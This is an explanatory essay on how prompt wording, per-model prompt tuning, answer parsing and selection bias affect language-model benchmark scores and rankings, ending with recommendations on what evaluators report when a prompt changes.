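Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, argue that a fixed prompt shows how a model performs with that prompt and may underestimate what it can do. They connected HELM, a widely used evaluation framework, to DSPy, a library that builds and tunes prompts. They then tested six models on seven benchmarks with five kinds of prompt:

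| Prompt | Description | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| HELM baseline | Zero-shot, with no request for reasoning | 60.5% |
| Zero-Shot Predict | The same instruction in DSPy's template | 61.4% |
| Zero-Shot CoT | Adds a request for step-by-step reasoning | 66.2% |
| BFRS | Also adds up to three solved examples, chosen in 16 trials | 66.5% |
| MIPROv2 | Tunes the examples and the instruction in 13 trials | 66.2% |

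With its best prompt, each model beat its baseline by about 6 points on average, and the ranking changed on five of the seven benchmarks. This seems like strong evidence for tuning, but most of the gain came from asking for reasoning, which needs no tuning. The main reversals that the paper describes also appear when every model gets the same Zero-Shot CoT prompt:

| Benchmark and models | Baseline | Shared Zero-Shot CoT | Each model's best |
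|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro: Claude 3.7 Sonnet / o3 Mini | 76.3 / 77.1 | 79.7 / 76.2 | 80.6 / 78.4 |
| GSM8K: GPT-4o / Gemini 2.0 Flash | 81.1 / 84.0 | 90.7 / 83.1 | 90.7 / 84.2 |
| MedCalc-Bench: Claude 3.7 Sonnet / o3 Mini | 21.0 / 34.0 | 35.3 / 34.2 | 35.3 / 34.7 |

An evaluator who already uses zero-shot chain-of-thought would therefore have seen these reversals without tuning anything. Some of the gaps are too small to show which model is better. The study capped responses at under 200 tokens, which is short for written reasoning, so truncation may also have affected the models' ranking.

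The case for tuning each model's prompt is stronger when a company is choosing a model for one application, because its developers will tune the prompt anyway. *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) found that tuning changed the ranking of models and which one would be chosen for a task. It used only two optimisers and did not repeat the tuning runs, so some of those changes could be due to chance.

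### The case for a fixed prompt

As Aali and colleagues note, HELM's creators chose simple, generic prompts to encourage models that work without "model-specific incantations". Most people who use a model won't run a prompt optimiser first, so a model that needs special wording is less useful to them. Other researchers can also reproduce a fixed prompt more easily than a tuning process.

A fixed prompt also leaves less room for a developer to favour its own model. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) simulated such favouritism on a leaderboard for embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for tasks such as search. Giving one model its best prompt while the others kept their defaults changed the rankings meaningfully. A developer could do this unintentionally by reporting the prompt that worked best in its own tests.

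Putting equal effort into each model's prompt doesn't guarantee equal benefit either. In *RLPE*, Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to write prompts for another model, gpt-oss-20b, after reading ten of its responses. On the Enigmata logic puzzles, the prompts raised gpt-oss-20b's accuracy by 16.8 points on average. The prompt writer, which had learned what worked for gpt-oss, then wrote ten prompts for each of five other models, using each model's own responses. Accuracy rose by 12.3 points for the closely related gpt-oss-120b and by 1.2 for GPT-5 nano, but fell by 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 2.7 for GPT-5.4 nano and 3.4 for Gemma 4 26B.

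### Several prompts for every model

A compromise is to give every model the same set of prompts and report both the average and the spread. *Measured or Real?* (2026) combined four wordings of the instruction with four orders of the answer options, giving 16 versions of each question. It then averaged the gap between two models over all of them:

$$\hat{\Delta} = \frac{1}{nC}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{c=1}^{C}(A_{ic} - B_{ic})$$

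Here $n$ is the number of questions and $C$ is the number of versions. $A_{ic}$ is 1 if model A answers question $i$ correctly in version $c$ and 0 otherwise, and $B_{ic}$ is the same for model B. Averaging makes the comparison depend less on any one version, but the result still applies only to the versions in the set.

Karmakar and Chatterjee recommend reporting the spread, a model's best accuracy across prompts minus its worst. They excluded the reasoning prompt from the spread because of the scoring fault. On MMLU-Pro, the spread over the other four prompts was 1.4 points for Mistral 7B and 18.8 for Qwen2.5 7B. The five main models' accuracies ranged only from about 16% to 29%, so changing the prompt could affect accuracy more than changing the model. Model size did not predict the spread well.

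Some spread is due to chance. With 500 questions, an accuracy of 25% and four equally good prompts, the expected spread is about 4 points if errors are independent across prompts, and about 2 if they correlate at 0.75. Mistral's spread of 1.4 points is therefore no evidence that the wording affected its accuracy. The spread also tends to grow as an evaluator adds prompts, so it is comparable only between models tested with the same prompts.

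A large spread may also reflect answers the scorer couldn't parse. A 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 had a spread of 56.8 points on ARC-Challenge. The model was trained to reason before answering, but with these prompts its responses were limited to 32 tokens, and the scorer looked for the letter at the start of the response or in its last line. Calculating the spread from lenient scores would show how much of it comes from differences in the answers themselves.

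Testing several prompts can also show which parts of a ranking are reliable. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, tested 15 models with three prompts. Some models moved by up to seven places in the overall ranking, mostly in the middle, where scores were close together, but the strongest and weakest groups stayed apart with all three prompts. Rankings were less stable in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025), where the ranks of seven models answering questions about images varied substantially across 48 equivalent prompt formats.

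A shared set of prompts with lenient scoring seems the best default for comparing models' reasoning. It reduces the influence of any one wording, and nobody has to judge how much tuning is fair.

### Tuning for the grader

Optimisers usually try to raise the strict score, which they can do by making answers easier for the grader to read as well as more accurate. Singhal and colleagues, for example, told their prompt writer how answers to BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems, are graded. The grader looks for a last line of the form "The answer is X." If that line is missing, it reads the first line of the response instead and usually misses the answer. They therefore instructed that the prompt must make the model "always finish with that exact line".

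This instruction was sensible, and the frontier models that served as rival prompt writers received it too, but it makes the result harder to interpret. The trained writer's prompts raised gpt-oss-20b's accuracy by 12.2 points, to 27.5%. The baseline prompt had already asked for the same last line, so revealing the format does not explain the gain. A firmer reminder might still have made more answers parseable, while other parts of the prompt, such as an instruction to check each step, might have improved the reasoning. Scoring both sets of responses leniently would separate these effects.

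PlanBench asks for a series of moves to rearrange blocks, and its grader treats every line that describes a move as part of the plan, even if the line belongs to the model's working. A prompt can therefore raise the score by getting the model to leave its working out of the reply, even if the plan is no better. Tuning for the lenient score would reduce such effects, but it might then favour prompts that exploit the judge's mistakes.

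### Why the best of ten prompts looks too good

Suppose a model's true accuracy is 60% with each of ten prompts, so none is really better than the others. On a test with 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond, the standard error of each score is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{198}} \approx 0.035$$

or about 3.5 points. Some prompts will score above 60% by chance and others below, and the highest score will usually be too high. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the highest of ten is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true value. This adds about 5.4 points, so the evaluator would expect to report 65.4% for a model whose true accuracy is 60%.

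In practice the errors are correlated, because all ten prompts use the same questions. If the questions happen to be easy, all ten scores rise together, which doesn't affect which prompt comes first. Only the part of the error that differs between prompts inflates the winner's score. If the errors have correlation $\rho$, then

$$\text{inflation} \approx m_K \times \mathrm{SE} \times \sqrt{1-\rho}$$

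where $m_K$ is the average of the highest of $K$ standard normal values. A correlation of 0.75 halves the inflation, to about 2.7 points. At 60% accuracy, this correlation means that any two prompts would receive different marks on about 12% of the questions.

| Equally good prompts tried | Inflation, independent errors | Inflation, correlation of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 points | 1.0 point |
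| 5 | 4.0 points | 2.0 points |
| 10 | 5.4 points | 2.7 points |
| 50 | 7.8 points | 3.9 points |

A developer who tries ten prompts on its own model and one on an equally good rival can expect to lead by 2.7 points, even with correlated errors. With a correlation of 0.9, though, the inflation from ten prompts is only 1.7 points. Trying ten prompts on both models cancels most of the bias, but not all of it if one model's answers vary more between prompts.

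When some prompts really are better, part of the winner's lead over the average prompt will hold up on new questions, about half if the real differences between prompts are as large as the chance ones. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) tested this by choosing the best of several rewritten prompts on small sets of questions, then measuring its gain on separate questions. The share of the gain that held up was about what a model of random noise predicted.

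*SOTA or Luck?* (2026) points out that choosing the top model from a leaderboard has the same effect. If developers also choose their prompts using the test questions, luck raises the winner's score through both the choice of prompt and the choice of model.

### Separate questions and equal budgets

An evaluator can avoid an inflated score by choosing the prompt on one set of questions and then running only that prompt on another, because luck on the tuning questions does not carry over to the test questions. This works only if the evaluator accepts the result, since trying another prompt after seeing the test score means tuning on the test questions too.

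A fair comparison also requires tuning every model with the same number of trials and questions, the same optimiser and starting prompt, and the same information about the grader given to the optimiser. Aali and colleagues used the same number of trials for every model and set aside separate questions for choosing prompts. Their most expensive tuning run cost less than $10, so cost need not be an obstacle.

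Tuning a prompt on questions separate from the test prevents inflated scores but does not guarantee a good prompt. For MMLU-Pro, the optimisers compared prompts on only 35 questions, so each prompt's score on them had a standard error of about 8 points. The optimiser could easily have chosen a poor prompt by chance. MIPROv2's prompt for Llama 3.3 70B scored 56.5% on the test, compared with 68.5% for the untuned Zero-Shot CoT prompt and 64.7% for the baseline.

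Two details weaken the separation between tuning and testing in this study. The "best" score for each model is its highest test score from the five kinds of prompt, so some selection bias remains. The tuning and test questions may also overlap on two benchmarks, although the paper states that neither optimiser saw the test questions. It lists 448 tuning questions and 446 test questions for GPQA, whose main set contains only 448 questions, and 308 of each for MedBullets, a medical test. If they do overlap, the tuned scores on these benchmarks may be too high.

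### Developers' own test set-ups

Developers releasing a new model often test rival models themselves, and how they test them can affect the comparison. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) compares Microsoft's phi-4 with other models using simple-evals, a public framework from OpenAI. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B scored 66.3% on MATH and 78.9% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, whereas Meta had reported 77% and 88%. In a footnote, Microsoft suggests that Llama models may have particular trouble with the framework's strict formatting, and explains that it used the framework because it is reproducible.

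The choice affected the report's claim that phi-4 is better at coding than any other open-weight model in the comparison, including the much larger Llama models. Phi-4 scored 82.6% on HumanEval, but with Meta's figure, Llama would have been about five points ahead. On MATH, phi-4's lead would have shrunk from 14 points to about three. Meta's set-up may have differed in other ways, so formatting may not explain the whole gap. The framework may also have lowered phi-4's score on DROP, which Abdin and colleagues believe understates its ability. They used Microsoft's own prompts and extraction for several other benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro.

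Liquid AI (2025), in *LFM2 Technical Report*, instead adapted its tests to individual models. Its harness allows for the output quirks of its own LFM2 models and of Qwen3, Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and Granite 4.0. On GSM8K, where every prompt had five solved examples, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 also received extra instructions to improve their performance. Because the Gemma models did badly with strict scoring, Liquid AI reported a loose score, which accepts a correct answer within a longer string.

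These changes helped Liquid AI's competitors, but probably not equally. Qwen3 4B received no extra instruction and scored 68.5% on GSM8K, below the 82.4% of LFM2-2.6B. Yet it scored 85.6% on MATH-500, which is much harder, and 81.8% on GSM8K problems in six other languages. Two smaller Qwen3 models also did worse on GSM8K than on either of those tests. Nguyen and colleagues measured 88.3% on GSM8K for Qwen3 4B with forced JSON, so the prompt or parser is a more likely cause of the low score than weak arithmetic. With a more suitable setup, Qwen3 4B might well have beaten LFM2-2.6B.

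## What to report when a prompt has been changed

Liquid AI's harness may have put Qwen3 4B at a disadvantage, but readers can notice the problem only because the company reported which models got extra instructions. Most published scores come with far less detail. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined about 102,000 reported results for 5,816 models in *Evaluation Cards*. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the record lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt template or token limit.

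When several organisations had reported the same metric for the same model, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. This comparison covers little of the data, because 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one organisation. Different prompts may explain some of the disagreement, but readers can't check that unless evaluators publish their prompts.

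### The record of a change

Each item below prevents a particular misreading:

| What to report | Misreading it prevents |
|---|---|
| Full text of the old and new prompts | Assuming that only the answer line changed, when the new wording also cut the reasoning short |
| Reason for the change | Taking a repair for one model's habits as a neutral edit |
| Who or what tuned the prompt, for which models and on which questions | Taking a score on the tuning questions as a score on new ones |
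| Number of variants tried | Taking a lucky prompt for a better one |
| Extractor code and version | Taking a change in the parser for a change in the model |
| Scoring rule for unparsed answers | Comparing a score that drops failures with one that counts them as wrong |
| Token limit, and any reruns with a higher one | Taking unfinished answers for wrong ones |
| Parse and truncation rates for each model | Assuming that every model lost the same share of marks |

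Evaluators should report the original and changed prompts word for word. A summary such as "we clarified the answer format" could describe a new last line or an instruction that stopped the model from reasoning. Summaries can also be unreliable. For example, the main text and appendix of the paper by Do and colleagues give different wordings of an MMLU prompt.

*PetriBench* (Koussios, Jäger and colleagues, 2026) tests reasoning about systems that change step by step. The paper gives its exact templates, its token limits and each model's reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before answering. Koussios, Jäger and colleagues also release the questions, the programs that generate them and the evaluation code. On the hard questions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 31.3% at medium effort and 77.8% at the highest setting, so a change in reasoning effort could easily outweigh the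 effect of a new prompt.

When evaluators explain why they changed a prompt, they should also say where they looked for problems. For example, a developer might check only its own model, find that 8% of its answers can't be parsed, and reword the prompt to suit that model. The change may be sensible, but rival models would keep losing marks for parse failures that nobody examined.

Evaluators should report how many prompt variants they tried, including discarded ones, so that readers can judge how much luck may have helped the winning prompt. They should also report how they chose the winner, because picking the prompt with the best parse rate on separate questions is much safer than picking the one with the best test score.

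Readers need the extractor's code, because a label such as "strict" isn't enough to explain differences like the one between Verma's GSM8K scores for Qwen3-8B.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) has an unusually specific rule for unparsed answers. When a response had no scorable answer within the token limit but looked as if one would follow, the researchers collected new responses to the unscorable questions until fewer than 10% of that model's responses on the benchmark were unscorable. They excluded any score for which more than 75% were still unscorable. Readers can tell from this that the analysis could include a score with only a quarter of the responses scorable. The number of retries for each model would also be useful, since every retry is another chance to answer.

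Retries also affect what a token limit means. *RSI Arena* (2026) lists a limit for each benchmark and explains that when an answer reached it, the researchers asked again with a limit of 65,536 tokens. A reader who saw only the first limit might wrongly blame truncation for a low score. The researchers also checked their harness by running one model on six benchmarks with published scores, and the largest difference was 2.7 points. This is reassuring about the harness in general, but testing one model can't show how well the harness handles the ways other models format their answers.

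### Why each model needs its own parse rate

Larni and colleagues report the parse-error rate, one of their main metrics, beside each model's average score. In their leaderboard for thinking mode with four solved examples, GPT-OSS-20B had both the highest average (81.8%) and the highest parse-error rate (3.6%), so its lead didn't come from following the format better than the other models.

DeepSeek-R1-32B scored 1.5 points below Gemma 4 31B, but 2.7% of its responses failed to parse and none of Gemma's did, so their ranking could depend on what those responses contained. Larni and colleagues also disclose that their parser has a fallback for one model that wraps its answers in bold markers, so readers can ask whether other models needed a similar fallback.

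Without a parse rate, a low score can be hard to interpret. In *PetriBench*, half the questions have yes-or-no answers and the rest have whole-number answers that are hard to guess, so random guessing would score about 25%. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 21.3% on the hard questions, roughly four standard errors below that. Its reasoning may have led it systematically to wrong answers, or some responses may have had no parseable answer. The main results give only accuracy, so readers can't tell these explanations apart.

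### When old and new scores can share a table

If earlier results used the old prompt, the evaluator should report scores under both prompts for at least one model from those results, and preferably several, because the effect of the change can differ between models.

Strict scores are the easiest to misuse. Suppose an older model scored 70% with the old prompt, and the harness missed its correct answers to another 6% of the questions. A newer model scores 73% with the new prompt, and the harness misses its correct answers to only 0.5%. In a single column of strict scores, the newer model leads by 3 points. If the prompt change had no effect on lenient scores, the older model leads on those by 2.5 points, with 76% against 73.5%.

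Whether results can share a column depends on how the scores changed when the same models ran with both prompts:

| Effect of the new prompt | Strict scores | Lenient scores |
|---|---|---|
| Neither score changed beyond a small preset margin | Can share a column | Can share a column |
| Only the strict score changed | Separate columns | Can share a column |
| The lenient score changed | Separate columns | Separate columns and a new label |
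| The data can't rule out an important change in the lenient score | Separate columns | Separate columns and a new label |

This also assumes that the questions, token limit and scoring method stayed the same. The last row is cautious because an unnecessary label is only a small nuisance, but mixing scores that aren't comparable in one column can put the wrong model first.

An evaluator can't run a retired model with the new prompt, but can still score its old responses leniently if they were saved. If not, the old score should stay in a separate column. Adding other models' average gain to it would be little better than a guess, because the gain depends on how many correct answers the harness missed for each model.

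The new label should appear next to the score. A version number works well. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends labels such as "v1.0.0" in *Best Practice*, its guide for outside evaluators. The first number marks a significant change to the design, the second an addition or adjustment, and the third a bug fix.

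If a prompt fix changes the lenient score, the first number should change, even if the edit was only a few words and may look like a bug fix to the person who made it. An extractor repair can be a real bug fix and still produce strict scores that can't be compared with earlier ones, as when Peter and colleagues' new number rule raised GPT-5's French score by ten points. The old responses then need rescoring with the new extractor before the old and new scores go in the same column.

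### What official guidance recommends

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released the first public draft of its guidelines on automated benchmarks, *NIST AI 800-2*, on 30 January 2026. Its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the practices as preliminary and their adoption as voluntary. NIST accepted comments until 31 March. The International Network's guide, which Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources published on 24 July, still links to the draft.

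In passages quoted in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), NIST emphasises documenting evaluation settings and cautions that differences in prompt format "may introduce random or systematic variations" that the statistical analysis does not cover. NIST also advises evaluators to "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results" and lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

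Item-level results are especially useful for judging a prompt fix, because a reader who has the marks for each question under both prompts can run McNemar's test without access to the model. With transcripts, a reader can also apply a different extractor or look for correct answers that the harness missed.

The Princeton researchers want NIST to go further and recommend testing each task several times and with reworded instructions. They tested 14 models as agents, which use tools to carry out tasks, and found that the models often handled technical faults well but failed after trivial changes in wording. Those tests involved tasks such as customer service, so they are only indirect evidence about benchmarks where a model answers a single question. Still, results for a few neutral rewordings would help readers judge whether the new format instruction had more effect than they did.

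The International Network advises evaluators to record what they changed in each version of a prompt, why they changed it and how it affected the results. They should also list the settings they tried and discarded. Full logs should include the responses of the tested model and any judge model, the prompt templates, the scoring configuration and the exact version of the code.

The network separates how models generate answers from how evaluators score them. Evaluators should always score every model the same way, but prompts can differ if the goal is to find out what each model can do. A results table can therefore use a prompt tuned for each model, but it should not use a looser answer extractor for only some of them.

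Its advice on splitting the questions is less suited to format fixes. It suggests, as a starting point, using two to five questions for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. On GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, that would leave 40 to 59 for the final test. At 60% accuracy, the standard error would be 6 to 8 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for the full set.

A format fix needs nearly the opposite split, with a small tuning set and a large test set. If 10% of answers can't be parsed, 100 tuning questions will produce about ten failures, which is usually enough to see what is going wrong. Showing that the fix barely changed the lenient score can take thousands of test questions. The network says that its percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of questions matters more, so a smaller tuning set is consistent with its advice.

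The network also recommends reading transcripts for formatting errors and subtle refusals, and checking automated scoring against human judgements. But it doesn't ask evaluators to publish a parse rate or to state how they score unparsed answers, which are two of the most useful facts about a prompt fix.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation department (ISED), recommends that evaluators disclose the equation or code that produces the score. It also recommends reporting the version and prompt of any model used as a judge, how far people checked any automated scoring, and the evaluators' relationship with the evaluated model's developer. When a prompt has been changed, disclosing that relationship would let readers see whether the person who chose the new wording had a reason to favour one model.

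The post recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has an interval of 74% to 89%. It suggests that if two models' intervals overlap, there may be no statistical reason to think one is better. When two prompts are tested on the same questions, a paired interval for the change is much more informative than two separate intervals.

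Evaluators can't always publish full transcripts. ISED recommends withholding some test questions so that developers can't train on them, and transcripts can reveal those questions because a model's reasoning often repeats them. An evaluator with a private test can still publish the prompt template, the extractor and the parse rates, and share the transcripts only with trusted reviewers. A few invented questions, published with the model's real responses, would show readers what typical parse failures look like.

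### Deciding in advance what counts as a fix

A full record can still be selective if the evaluator chose the rules after seeing the scores. One safeguard is preregistration, or recording the plan before collecting the results. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol in which evaluators set their goals, design the evaluation, write a project plan and then register it. They can change the plan later, but must document and justify each departure.

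For an evaluation with free-text reasoning, the plan could include the prompt, extractor, token limit and scoring rule for failures. It could also specify when the evaluator will change the prompt. For example, the evaluator might agree to reword it if more than 3% of any model's finished responses go unparsed in a pilot. They would accept the new wording only if the interval for the change in the lenient score lies between −1 and +1 points. The rule would apply to every model, including the evaluator's own.

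Carro, Burnell and colleagues note that most jurisdictions require researchers to register their plans for clinical trials, and argue that registration reduces selective reporting and false positives. They are particularly concerned about companies that evaluate their own products, which have a strong incentive to choose flattering comparisons or metrics. The International Network also considers preregistration best practice. Its definition includes reviewing and approving the experiments and a draft of the report before the evaluator starts working with the model.

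Preregistration doesn't stop an evaluator from trying several prompts privately and registering the one that did best, so the plan should mention any earlier trials. It is also hard to predict every way a new model will write its answers, so the extractor may need an unplanned repair. Making the repair is better than leaving a known fault in place, as long as the report identifies it as unplanned.

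### Shared reporting formats

Even complete records are hard to compare if every organisation uses its own layout. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* counts more than two dozen evaluation harnesses and notes that scores from supposedly identical evaluations can differ by as much as 20 points. In one case, researchers at Hugging Face traced conflicting MMLU scores for the same Llama model to different harnesses.

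Every Eval Ever is a shared format and public repository for evaluation records. According to Reuel and colleagues, the format holds both overall scores and results for individual questions, and converters can import runs from HELM, lm-evaluation-harness and Inspect. The format also has fields for the prompt template, token limit, temperature and reasoning settings. If evaluators submit question-level results for both prompts, other people can compare them without working out how each harness stores its data.

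*Evaluation Cards* combines these records with information about the benchmarks and models. It flags missing settings and differences in set-up between results. Its reproducibility check relies mainly on the generation and prompt settings, so a record could pass without including the extractor or the rule for failures. Reuel and colleagues leave decisions made along the way, such as pilot runs and mid-run repairs, to linked documents like preregistrations. The number of discarded prompts probably belongs there too.

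A shared format is useful only if people fill it in. Among results that both a developer and an outside party had reported, the developers' records contained none of the basic reproducibility fields, and the outside parties' records contained 16.6% of them. Some companies may have published these details outside the repository. A well-designed format also won't help if the harness doesn't save the prompt or count parse failures.

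### A sample disclosure

The essential facts can fit in a short paragraph, with the full prompts and code in a linked repository. Here is a disclosure for an invented evaluation of one model:

> Because about 9% of Model A's answers could not be parsed, we replaced "Give your answer" with "End with one line: Answer: X". One author tried four wordings on 200 questions outside the test set and kept the one with the highest parse rate. We ran both prompts on 4,000 test questions, with a limit of 8,192 tokens. Extractor v1.3 takes the last match, and unparsed answers count as wrong. The parse rate rose from 91.2% to 99.1%, while truncation stayed at 0.6%. The strict score rose from 63.0% to 68.4%. The lenient score, from a judge model, fell from 68.9% to 68.7%. The 95% interval for that change is −0.9 to +0.5 points, which is within our preset limit of 1 point, so earlier lenient scores remain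 comparable. Full prompts, code and responses are online.

It replaces this sentence:

> We made minor changes to the prompt to ensure reliable answer extraction.
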